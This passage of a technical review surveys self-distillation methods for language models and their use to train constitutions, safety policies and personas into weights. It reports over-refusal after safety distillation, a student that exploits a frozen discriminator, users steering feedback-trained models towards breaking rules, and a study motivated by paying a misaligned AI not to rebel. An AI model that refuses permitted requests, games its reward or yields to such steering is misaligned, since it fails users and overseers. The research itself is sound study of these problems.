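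Four methods from early 2026 differ mainly in the teacher's input and how its weights change. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). Shenfeld and colleagues introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), and Hübotter and colleagues introduced self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced on-policy context distillation (OPCD).

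| Method | What the teacher sees | Teacher's weights | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | A worked solution | Frozen at the start | Qwen3-8B, four mathematics competitions: from 50.0% to 52.2% (GRPO: 51.3%) |
| SDFT | A demonstration, meaning an example answer to the same prompt | Moving average of the student's | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tool use: from 42.9% to 70.6% (SFT: 63.2%) |
| SDPO | Feedback on the attempt, or a correct attempt by the student | Moving average, or a mixture with the starting model | Qwen3-8B, programming problems: from 27.9% to 48.8% (GRPO: 41.2%) |
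| OPCD | Instructions, or lessons from earlier problems | Frozen at the start | Qwen3-8B, mathematics: from 75.0% to 79.7% (off-policy context distillation: 78.5%) |

The main advantage of OPSD over GRPO was that it needed fewer generated tokens. On Qwen3-8B, SFT on the same worked solutions gave an average of 50.0%, while GRPO came within a point of OPSD. But GRPO sampled eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens for each problem, while OPSD sampled one and, in the efficiency test, stopped it at 1,024 tokens. In that test, on Qwen3-4B, OPSD matched GRPO with 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens. For every method, Zhao and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored best on the test problems, which inflates all the scores. They also found after publication that the student's prompts lacked the chat format used in the teacher's prompts, which may partly explain the results.

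In SDFT, a demonstration in the prompt made the teacher very accurate before any training. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right call for 42% of requests without a demonstration and for 100% with one. The prompt asked the model to write its own response, and in the 50 cases that Shenfeld and colleagues read, both the reasoning and the final call were valid. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT did, with a divergence of 0.68 nats compared with 1.26. SDFT retained general abilities better than SFT, but it needed about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time.

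The same approach can help when the examples leave out the reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length, on medical answers without reasoning. SFT shortened its responses and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7% and shortened its responses only slightly, because the teacher still reasoned in the model's usual way.

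SDPO can learn from a problem that the student always fails, because a runtime error or a failed test still gives the teacher information. GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero in that case. On the programming problems, SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its token-level scores into one number per answer, so the content of the feedback also contributed to the improvement.

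When the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong, SDPO shows the teacher one of the student's correct attempts from the same batch. In tests of science and tool use with two models, SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO scored higher in biology with both models.

OPCD usually gives the teacher context that applies to many prompts. In the mathematics experiment, Qwen3-8B solved problems without being told whether its answers were right, wrote general lessons from its solutions, and then acted as the teacher with those lessons in its prompt. The student scored 79.7% without the lessons in its prompt, while the original model scored 77.6% with them. When Ye and colleagues chose the lessons that helped most on a validation set, the student scored 80.9%.

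OPCD can also train a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation) into a model's weights. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 59.4% of medical questions correctly without the prompt and 66.4% with it. After OPCD, it scored 76.3% without the prompt. It is not clear why students trained this way outperform the prompted model they copy. Ye and colleagues point to the additional training questions, but the training did not use their answers. Reverse KL may concentrate probability on the teacher's most likely answers, which are often correct. This can't fully explain the gain, because off-policy training with forward KL also outperformed the prompted model, at 71.0%.

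### Whether the teacher should change

A frozen teacher is stable but cannot benefit from what the student learns. The simplest alternative is to use the student's current weights for the teacher too, but three of the four papers found that this makes training unstable. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that a small random change in the student also changes the teacher, which can then reinforce that change at the next step.

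A moving average reduces this effect. After each step, the program replaces the teacher's weights φ with a mixture of the old teacher and the student's weights θ:

$$\phi \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\phi$$

At α = 0.01, the teacher takes about 69 steps to reflect half of a lasting change in the student. The table compares the options in the SDPO programming experiment and in an OPCD experiment with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target.

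| Teacher's weights | SDPO, Qwen3-8B | OPCD, Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Student's current weights | 36.1% | 18.8% |
| Frozen at the start | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| Moving average | 49.3% | – |
| Current teacher mixed with the starting model | 50.6% | – |

Results differ much more between a live teacher and any stable one than among the stable ones. SDFT gained more from a moving-average teacher than SDPO did, and a frozen teacher consistently did worse. Updating the teacher also lets the student outperform the initial teacher. In one set of SDPO runs, the teacher solved 42.5% of the programming problems before training, and the student eventually solved 48.3%.

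### What the model can do with the context

Giving a model privileged context makes it a useful teacher only if it can apply that context, and small models often cannot. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points better with a 14-billion-parameter one. OPSD raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B by only 1.2 points, less than GRPO did. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues found that adding the GRPO advantage to the SDPO score helped their weakest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

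The model size required also depends on the task and the context. *An on-policy, sample-efficient NLP post-training approach not requiring verification*, an undated LessWrong forum proposal for a method much like OPSD, estimated that the method would need a model with at least 20 billion parameters, but OPSD later improved a model with 4 billion.

Researchers have not been able to elicit some behaviours with any context that they have tried. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to use SDFT to train a model that answers directly to reason step by step first. A few examples in the prompt did not change how the model wrote enough to make it a good teacher.

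More context can also make the teacher worse. Hübotter and colleagues tried several combinations for SDPO:

| Context given to the teacher | Student's accuracy after training | Teacher's new answer gives the same test output as the student's attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9% | 13.7% |
| A correct attempt by the student, if one exists | 42.6% | 12.1% |
| Both | 48.3% | 10.1% |
| Both, plus the attempt being scored | 44.5% | 30.0% |

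The first two kinds of information complement each other. Adding the student's attempt makes the teacher more likely to repeat it, including its mistakes. Ye and colleagues saw a similar problem when they put old solutions into the prompt of Qwen3-8B. Its mathematics accuracy fell from 75.1% to 70.5%, whereas lessons drawn from such solutions raised it to 77.4%. The lessons worked best for the model that wrote them. Smaller models did worse with Qwen3-8B's lessons in their own prompts, but improved when Qwen3-8B acted as their teacher with the lessons in its prompt.

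Context that contains facts the student cannot work out also causes difficulty. *dOPSD* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhu and colleagues in which the context differs for every prompt and is missing when the student is in use. The student can then learn only a weak consensus of the teachers it saw in training. With forward KL, this consensus is the average of the teachers' probabilities over the cases that the student cannot tell apart.

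The assistant that should admit ignorance might, for example, be asked for the years of obscure treaties, and rate ten years as equally likely for each treaty. The teacher has the right year in its context and gives that year a probability of 0.9 and an admission of ignorance 0.1. Averaged over many such treaties, the teacher's probabilities are 0.09 for each of the ten years and 0.1 for the admission. A student that matches this average will state a year in 90% of its answers and the right year in only 9%. Giving the teacher an instruction to admit ignorance, instead of the answer, avoids this problem because the instruction is the same for every question and does not reveal the right year.

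The LessWrong proposal calls such information "impossible knowledge". It suggests combining the teacher's logits with the student's to form the target, so that the teacher has little effect on tokens to which the student assigns very low probability. The proposal includes no large experiment, so it is mainly useful for identifying the problem.

### Learning from users' follow-up messages

A user's next message often contains feedback on the previous answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this message as the privileged context for SDPO. The teacher reads the conversation, including the next message, and scores the previous answer. For example, when a user asks for a more formal version of an email, the teacher penalises words such as "Hey" and "Just" in the first draft. If the next message is an unrelated arithmetic question,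 the scores are close to zero and the model hardly changes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a collection that favours conversations in which users express dissatisfaction or ask for changes. These are the results for the two Qwen models:

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate in general conversation) | 49.3% → 51.9% | 37.9% → 46.1% |
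| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9% → 85.0% | 81.9% → 83.2% |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and programming) | 14.0% → 15.5% | 9.0% → 7.8% |

The gains were smaller for two Olmo models. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly on the first two tests but lost 0.6 points on the third. SFT on the answers in the WildFeedback conversations cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval win rate to 18.9%, so the improvement did not come from imitating those answers.

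This was off-policy training, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in the conversations. The on-policy version updates the model after each exchange. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested it with another language model playing a user who preferred short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preference reversed, the trained model soon adapted to the new preference. But the language model that played the user also judged the summaries, so the test does not show how well the method would work with real people.

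Anyone who can write follow-up messages can influence this kind of training. Users could reward misleading answers or gradually steer the model towards breaking its rules, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the method cannot distinguish such feedback from ordinary feedback. They suggest adding principles to the prompt to guide how the teacher interprets the user's message, but did not test this.

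### When the teacher gives only text

Companies that sell access to their models often return text without token probabilities, so a developer cannot compute the usual log-ratios. The simplest response is SFT on the teacher's answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, propose generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which also trains on the student's text:

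1. Collect one answer from the teacher for each prompt.
2. Train the student briefly on these answers with SFT, and train a second network, the discriminator, to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
3. Let the student write new answers, and use the discriminator's scores as rewards in GRPO.
4. Update the discriminator on the student's new answers, and return to step 3.

The discriminator learns from the same Bradley–Terry loss as a reward model, with the teacher's answer always marked as the winner. It scores each whole answer with one number, so GAD loses the dense signal and is closer to reinforcement learning with a learned reward than to ordinary on-policy distillation. However, scoring whole answers lets the student and teacher use different tokens.

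The largest student in the GAD paper was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. On a test of ordinary chat requests scored by GPT-4o, GAD raised the student's score from 50.0 to 52.1, while SFT raised it to 50.6 and the teacher scored 51.7. The student started within two points of the teacher, so matching it on this test is weak evidence that the two are equally capable. In almost all the comparisons with SFT and with the untrained models, human judges preferred GAD more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

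The discriminator had to be updated during training. A student trained with a frozen discriminator began to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while training with an updated one remained stable for thousands of steps. Ye and Benton used the same remedy for over-optimisation when they kept retraining their grader. Skipping the discriminator's early training lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below SFT alone.

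A developer can also replace the discriminator with written criteria. *TAD* (2026) describes a method called ROPD, which compares the teacher's and student's answers to a prompt, turns the differences into a rubric and scores new answers against it. A rubric is easier to inspect than a discriminator's score.

### A weak model's change as a target

Ordinary distillation from a weaker model can make a stronger student worse. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, get round this by copying how reinforcement learning changed the weak model. They compare its probabilities before and after that training, and apply the ratio to the stronger student. If S₀ is the student before distillation, W₀ and W₁ are the weak model before and after reinforcement learning, and α is the strength of the KL penalty, the ideal result is:

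$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto S_0(y \mid x)\left(\frac{W_1(y \mid x)}{W_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

As in DPO, the log-ratio between a trained policy and its reference can stand in for the reward. A small example with α = 1 shows the effect:

| Token | Weak model before | Weak model after | Ratio | Student before | Student's new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
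| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Copying the trained weak model would lower the student's probability for A from 0.6 to 0.4. But training had raised the weak model's probability for A, and the new target raises the student's too.

Feng and colleagues tested this method, which they call Direct-OPD, using JustRL-1.5B and the model it was trained from. JustRL-1.5B scores 51.3% on AIME 2024, and the student, R1-Distill-7B, started at 56.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation from JustRL-1.5B lowered the student's score to about 50%, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1%. With the same pair of models, Direct-OPD raised Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6% and Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3%.

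The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight processors, not counting the reinforcement learning on the weak model. In a full run, Feng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took 160 hours on 32 processors for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training the smaller model and transferring the result to the larger one used about 5,150 processor-hours, compared with 10,240 for training the larger one directly, and the 7-billion-parameter model ended up more accurate.

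The ratio becomes unreliable when the student writes text to which both weak models assign low probability. In one comparison, training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer gave 48.8%, against 45.6% with 6,000. This may be because the weak models' scores were less meaningful later in the answers. The best strength for the KL penalty also varied between pairs of models, so Feng and colleagues adjust it during training. The developer needs token probabilities from both versions of the weak model, which rules out most models available only through a paid service.

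### Does distillation only postpone reinforcement learning?

Distillation does not remove the need for reinforcement learning when no available prompt or existing model produces the target behaviour, because someone must first train the teacher that way. Yang and colleagues had to run GRPO before they had a mathematics teacher to distil, and Direct-OPD depends on a weak model already trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation can still reduce the total compute if the reinforcement learning is run on a smaller model or its result is shared. Feng and colleagues used the change in one weak model to improve three students.

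Self-distillation can also depend on a stronger model, though less obviously, through its training data. A more powerful model wrote the worked solutions for OPSD, and GPT-4o wrote the science demonstrations for SDFT. Neither method needs a stronger model's token probabilities, but both relied on its text in these experiments. SDPO can do without a stronger model because it learns from test results and the student's own successes. However, it is a form of reinforcement learning and still needs a way to check the answers.

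The objection fails when a prompt is enough to produce the behaviour. In one OPCD experiment, a system prompt raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at classifying harmful text from 30.7% to 69.5% before any training. Distillation then raised it to 83.1% without the prompt. An automated method had optimised the prompt, so creating the teacher took some work, but it did not require reinforcement learning on the model. The model's ability to follow instructions came from earlier post-training, which may have included reinforcement learning, but the developer does not have to repeat that training for each new behaviour.

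A developer can check which case applies before training. For the assistant that should admit ignorance, the developer adds the instruction to the prompt and asks questions with known answers. If the prompted model admits ignorance mostly on questions it would otherwise get wrong, it can serve as the teacher. If it hedges on everything, distillation will teach the student to do the same, and the developer will need a better instruction, examples based on what the model knows, or reinforcement learning with an answer key.

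## Instilling a disposition from a written description

Developers often have a description of the behaviour they want before they have any examples of it. The description may be a safety policy, a profile of a fictional character, or a constitution, which is a written account of the values or character a model should have. The quickest way to use the description is to put it in every prompt, but then the model has to process it in every conversation, and the behaviour lasts only while the description is there. Self-distillation can instead train the behaviour into the model's weights.

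The idea dates from 2021, when Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their prompt C contained example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They trained the model without the prompt to match the probabilities that the original model π₀ gave with it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid C, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

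The original method used forward KL on text from existing datasets, so it was off-policy. In Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022), a model instead uses written principles to give feedback on answers, and this feedback replaces human demonstrations. The main experiments since then keep the prompted teacher but let the student write the text.

### A risk-averse character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to be cautious with their own money and computing resources. The work was motivated by Thornley and MacAskill's argument that people could pay a misaligned but risk-averse AI agent to cooperate, because it would prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of gaining far more by rebelling.

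The constitution sets a precise degree of caution, known as constant absolute risk aversion. The agent values a change of x dollars at u(x), and the certainty equivalent CE(X) is the sure amount it considers as good as the gamble X:

$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}, \qquad \mathrm{CE}(X) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\alpha X}\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.01 \text{ per dollar}$$

Some versions of the constitution include these four worked examples:

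| Gamble | Average winnings | Certainty equivalent | Sure alternative | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $38 | $40 | Sure amount |
| 75% chance of $600 | $450 | $138 | $5 | Gamble |
| 10% chance of $100,000 | $10,000 | $11 | $3,000 | Sure amount |
| 95% chance of $2,000 | $1,900 | $300 | $150 | Gamble |

Beyond a few hundred dollars, a bigger prize adds almost nothing, so the agent turns down long shots but still accepts good bets. Training followed these steps:

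1. Write the constitution as eight first-person traits, with up to five more that give worked examples or values of u(x).
2. Put it in the system prompt of a frozen copy of the model, which becomes the teacher. The student has no system prompt, and training changes only a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter.
3. Draw 32 prompts from a set of 960, and let the student write four answers of up to 512 tokens to each.
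4. Let the teacher score every token, and update the student with the log-ratio from the basic training loop, which minimises reverse KL.
5. Repeat for 500 steps, which covers the prompts about 17 times and produces 24 to 31 million tokens of student text.

The 960 prompts are open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one that pays 20% more. None presents a choice among gambles with stated probabilities, which is the format of the main test.

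Dhoot and colleagues compared the students with three baselines trained on low-stakes questions in that format. SFT used 1,000 worked answers, and DPO used 600 pairs that favoured the risk-averse answer over the one with the highest average winnings. The third baseline, tie-training, was SFT with 300 of the questions replaced by ones whose best options were equal in value.

### Results in familiar and unfamiliar formats

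In the main test, the model chooses between gambles with medium, high and astronomical stakes. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format in four ways. They embedded the decision in a larger task, required a tool call, replaced numerical probabilities with words, or let the model divide a budget freely. The table gives the share of risk-averse choices that match the constitution's formula. For each model, the distilled student is the best of twelve, each trained on a different version of the constitution.

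| Model and format | Before training | Constitution in prompt | Distilled student | SFT | Tie-training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 44.3% | 84.6% | 53.7% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, changed | 55.3% | 82.2% | 89.5% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, original | 18.7% | 85.8% | 39.3% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, changed | 28.1% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 45.7% | 49.6% | 49.2% |
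| Gemma-4-12B, original | 9.7% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 65.6% | 59.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B, changed | 47.2% | 73.3% | 77.2% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 46.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B, original | 13.8% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 47.3% | 88.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, changed | 52.6% | 84.5% | 75.0% | 63.0% | 82.9% | 50.6% |

In the changed formats, the Qwen students averaged about 90% and 95%, while the baselines on the same models ranged from 46% to 57%. On Gemma, however, tie-training beat the distilled student at both sizes, SFT beat it at 12 billion parameters, and DPO did not beat it at either size.

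The Qwen baselines seem to have learned the test's format along with the behaviour. When asked to divide a budget, both SFT models gave answers with a median length of nine tokens and nearly always put everything into the gamble. The median correct share was 13%, and the distilled Qwen students put in a median of 16%.

Surprisingly, the same Qwen students did much worse in the original format. Its system prompt told every model to think briefly and not to explain its calculations, whereas the distilled students had no system prompt in the changed formats. One of the constitution's traits is to write out the full calculation before choosing, and the students' budget answers had median lengths of 2,451 and 3,924 tokens. The instruction to be brief may have suppressed what they had learned, although their teachers did well in both settings.

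The comparison favours distillation because the student was the best of twelve runs, while each baseline had only one. Dhoot and colleagues chose the student by its score in the original format, so luck in the changed formats did not affect the choice. A more basic limit is that the baselines differ from distillation in their prompts, amount of training and source of text. None of them used SFT on the teacher's answers to the same 960 prompts, which would have shown how much the student's own text contributed.

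### Avoiding every gamble

The Gemma-4-31B student scored 100% in three of the changed formats and 0% in the fourth, which asked it to divide a budget. On every question in that format, it put nothing into the gamble, usually answering in two tokens. The more cautious option was correct in the other three formats, so a model that avoids all gambles would score 100% on them.

A fifth test, not included in the averages above, consisted of questions on which the favourable gamble was the right choice. This student got all of them wrong, while its teacher got all of them right, so the student had learned to avoid risk even when the gamble was worth taking. The Gemma-4-12B student got 59% right and its teacher 58%, so that teacher was already over-cautious. Both Qwen students got at least 97% right.

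### Wording, training length and side effects

Dhoot and colleagues wrote each trait in two styles. A declarative trait describes the agent ("I am risk-averse"), while a procedural one describes what the agent does in a given situation. Declarative wording gave higher scores in the original format on all four models, with an average gain of 23 points on Gemma-4-31B and 4 to 6 points on the others. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that a declarative trait gives the model evidence about the kind of character it is playing, whereas a procedural one ties the behaviour to a situation.

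Adding detail to the description did not reliably raise scores. Worked examples usually lowered them. Listing values of the utility function raised scores by about 11 points on Gemma-4-31B but lowered them by about 6 on Gemma-4-12B.

The amount of training mattered more than most of these choices. The Gemma models barely changed over the first 2 million tokens, or roughly 35 to 40 steps, and then improved sharply. The Qwen models improved early and then levelled off. A low training loss did not predict success in the original format. By the end, Qwen3.8-27B matched its teacher more closely than Gemma-4-31B did (a difference of 0.010 to 0.016 nats per token, compared with 0.021 to 0.025), yet it scored far lower. The Qwen adapters left out many of the attention layers, so the difference between the families may be partly due to which weights training could change.

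The behaviour spread unevenly to other resources. The best Gemma-4-31B student went from 23% to 81% on questions about computing time, but stayed at 15% on questions about saving lives and reached only 26% on questions about a user's money. Tie-training reached 81% on the questions about a user's money, which isn't clearly better, because the constitution limits the agent's caution to its own resources and requires it to follow the user's attitude to risk.

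Training also made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The average rose from 7% to 26% on Gemma-4-31B and from 33% to 72% on Qwen3.8-27B. In a control, the constitution in the teacher's prompt described the keeper of a small mineral museum. This hardly changed the preference on the Gemma models but produced about half the increase on the Qwen models, so part of the effect there may have nothing to do with risk. Average scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 points of the starting model's.

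### From safety prompts to nonsense questions

Baseten's *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026) separates the source of the text from the type of signal more directly. Its researchers shortened and adapted the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on prompts about violence, incitement, crime and privacy. They compared five methods:

- on-policy self-distillation, with the constitution in the teacher's prompt
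- the same loss on answers that the prompted teacher wrote
- GRPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring answers against the constitution
- SFT on answers that the model had revised in response to Sonnet 4.6's criticism
- SFT on answers for which the 4-billion-parameter model did both the criticism and the revision

The test had little to do with the training prompts. It consisted of 50 questions, each with a nonsensical premise that a good answer had to reject. In one example, the share of AI code suggestions that developers accept has been rising by eight points a quarter, and the user asks how to reorganise code review once it reaches 100%. The researchers also rewrote another 50 such questions so that they made sense, to catch models that reject every premise.

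Only on-policy self-distillation improved the model's ability to spot nonsense, bringing it level with Gemini 3 Pro on this test. The resulting model did not wrongly refuse any of the repaired questions. The version trained on the teacher's text did no better than the starting model, even though it used the same teacher and constitution. GRPO did no better either, despite using a much stronger judge and twice as many steps.

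This is the cleanest evidence among these studies that dense, on-policy training helps a written principle to generalise, but it is limited. It comes from one small model and 50 questions, so a rejection rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. The results appear only in charts and don't include repeated training runs. Baseten sells model-training services, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of training method matters. Its researchers accept that they can't tell whether the model learned a principle or something narrower.

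### Training on a safety policy

New safety rules are often written long before anyone has collected examples of compliant answers. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model from the written rules, which are the "policy" in its title. A strong model such as GPT-5.4 reads the rules and writes requests that would violate them. The student then trains on these requests by on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher sees the rules in its context and the student does not. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, and training takes only 50 to 100 steps.

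Many of the generated requests teach the student nothing, because it already handles them safely. Wu and colleagues therefore have the student write an answer y_S without the rules and the teacher write an answer y_T with them, and compute:

$$s(x) = \bar{\ell}(y_S \mid x) - \bar{\ell}(y_T \mid x)$$

Here ℓ̄ is the student's average log-probability per token for an answer. A high score means that the student assigns a much lower probability per token to the rule-following answer than to its own answer. Training uses the requests with the highest scores.

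These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| | Successful attacks (average of four tests) | Harmless requests answered in full | Average on three ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Rules in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| SFT on safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| GRPO with a reward based on the rules | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

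PolicyAlign's advantage over SFT and GRPO in blocking attacks is about a point or less. Its advantage is clearer in refusing fewer harmless requests, and the pattern was similar for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On rules for medicine, law and finance, it also reduced harmful answers without much loss of ability. In finance, for example, the average harm score on one test fell from 4.29 to 2.21 out of 5, while the model still answered 99.3% of harmless requests, compared with 85.6% after SFT.

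Much of the benefit came from choosing the right requests. When self-distillation used randomly selected requests and the same amount of training, 26% of attacks succeeded on one of the harder tests and 28% on another. The rates for SFT were 14% and 18%, so self-distillation without the selection step would have been less safe than SFT.

### When the description changes everything else too

A written rule can change how the teacher writes as well as what it refuses. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found this in models that handle both images and text. They distilled a safety constitution into Qwen3-VL-4B and had other models compare its answers with the original model's. From a baseline of 50%, its win rate rose to 64.5% for safety but fell to 25% for helpfulness.

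Training made the model's answers shorter, more alike and more like stock refusals. When a user asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why they are abusive. The trained model declined to help and then condemned the practice in general terms. Its answers shared few words with the constitution, so it was not copying the text. The teacher also became brief and cautious when the constitution was in its prompt, and Wen and colleagues argue that reverse KL strengthened this tendency by penalising anything the teacher was unlikely to write. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain restored most of the helpfulness but removed nearly all of the safety gain.

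Wen and colleagues explain the side effect with a geometric model in which safety and expressiveness are directions that are not at right angles. A constitution mostly describes what to avoid, so training pushes the model away from unsafe answers. If the two directions partly oppose each other, part of that push also reduces expressiveness.

A test of compliance alone would not have shown the damage, since on one such test the model's score for answering harmless requests rose from 95.0% to 96.6%. PolicyAlign's evaluation relies on similar measures of compliance and ability, so it may not show whether its model's answers also became less useful.

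Wen and colleagues solved this by first fine-tuning the teacher, with the constitution in its prompt, on two kinds of answers. Some were the original model's ordinary answers, which taught the teacher to keep its usual style when the constitution was present. The others began as safe answers from stronger models. The original model rewrote these, and the researchers sampled the rewrites to match its usual lengths. With the new teacher, the student's win rates rose to 77.8% for safety and 81.3% for helpfulness. Training the teacher for five passes through its data instead of two cut the safety win rate to 55.7%. The method loses some of the appeal of starting from a written description, because it needs 5,000 training examples and answers from stronger models.

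*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves the teacher unchanged and trains on fewer of its corrections. The students are reasoning models, and the teacher's prompt contains guidelines for refusing harmful requests. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the disagreement between student and teacher, but 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety and mostly reflected differences in style and phrasing.

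To remove these, another model lists the token changes that matter for safety, such as a switch from complying to objecting or from carrying out a task to checking it for risks. Training ignores all other tokens. Liu and colleagues also measure how often the teacher can still steer an answer to a safe ending after the student has begun it. This rate falls sharply as the student's text gets longer, so training starts with 128-token answers and allows longer ones only when the teacher can steer at least 75% of them to a safe ending.

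| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Average on four reasoning tests | Tokens trained on per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8% | – |
| SFT on safe answers | 88.3% | 22.8% | 57.3% | 362 |
| GRPO | 83.7% | 13.4% | 60.0% | 934 |
| Self-distillation on every token | 83.5% | 6.8% | 60.5% | 654 |
| EOPSA | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7% | 7 |

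Choosing the tokens raised safety from 83.5% to 89.2% on its own, while limiting the length on its own raised it to 86.1%. Training only on tokens that marked a turn towards checking for risk, which occurred less than once in every two answers, was enough to reach 89.3%. The method did not always avoid over-refusal. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it raised safety from 45% to 96% but also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.4% to 14.6%. With self-distillation on every token, the refusal rate was 5.4%.

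### Keeping a persona in a long conversation

Persona training is a good test of compounding error, because one out-of-character reply becomes part of the prefix for every later reply. In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play characters from books. The teacher saw a profile of about 2,000 tokens describing the character's background, knowledge and way of speaking. By the final stage of training, the student saw only a summary of about 100 tokens. It still receives this summary in use, so the method shortens the prompt rather than removing it.

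The student held conversations of up to 40 turns with another model, and the teacher scored its replies. The loss relied mainly on reverse KL where the teacher was confident, as with a catchphrase or a fact about the character, and mainly on forward KL where many replies would be acceptable, as in a greeting. GPT-5.1 filtered out conversations that strayed too far from the character, and an added SFT term kept the writing fluent.

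| Method | Score on CharacterBench (out of 5) | Consistency at 10 turns | Consistency at 60 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.00 | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Reinforcement learning over several turns | 3.39 | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| OSPD | 3.51 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

A model distilled off-policy from a 72-billion-parameter teacher scored 3.27 on CharacterBench, and its consistency fell by 16.5 points between 10 and 60 turns, compared with 5.2 for OSPD. Replacing the student's conversations in OSPD with off-policy ones lowered its score from 3.51 to 3.29, a larger drop than removing any other single part caused. These results fit the theory that training on the student's own text limits the build-up of errors. But Xu and colleagues did not repeat runs with different random seeds, so the smaller differences, such as the one between OSPD and reinforcement learning on CharacterBench, may not be reliable.

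The students may have learned less about individual characters than the method's design suggests. On characters absent from training but from familiar genres, OSPD scored 3.44 and SFT 2.93. The gap of 0.51 is the same as in the main comparison, although the students could not have memorised these characters' profiles. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a general skill at staying in character from a short summary.

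### Two other routes from the same text

A developer can also turn a constitution into preference pairs or documents. Maiya and colleagues (2025) use preference pairs in *Open Character Training*. A teacher with the constitution in its prompt writes the preferred answer, the student writes the rejected one without seeing the constitution, and DPO trains the student on the pair. The student then writes reflections on its character and holds conversations with itself, and SFT on this text reinforces the character. According to Dhoot and colleagues, Maiya and colleagues found the resulting characters withstood adversarial prompts better than characters created with a system prompt alone.

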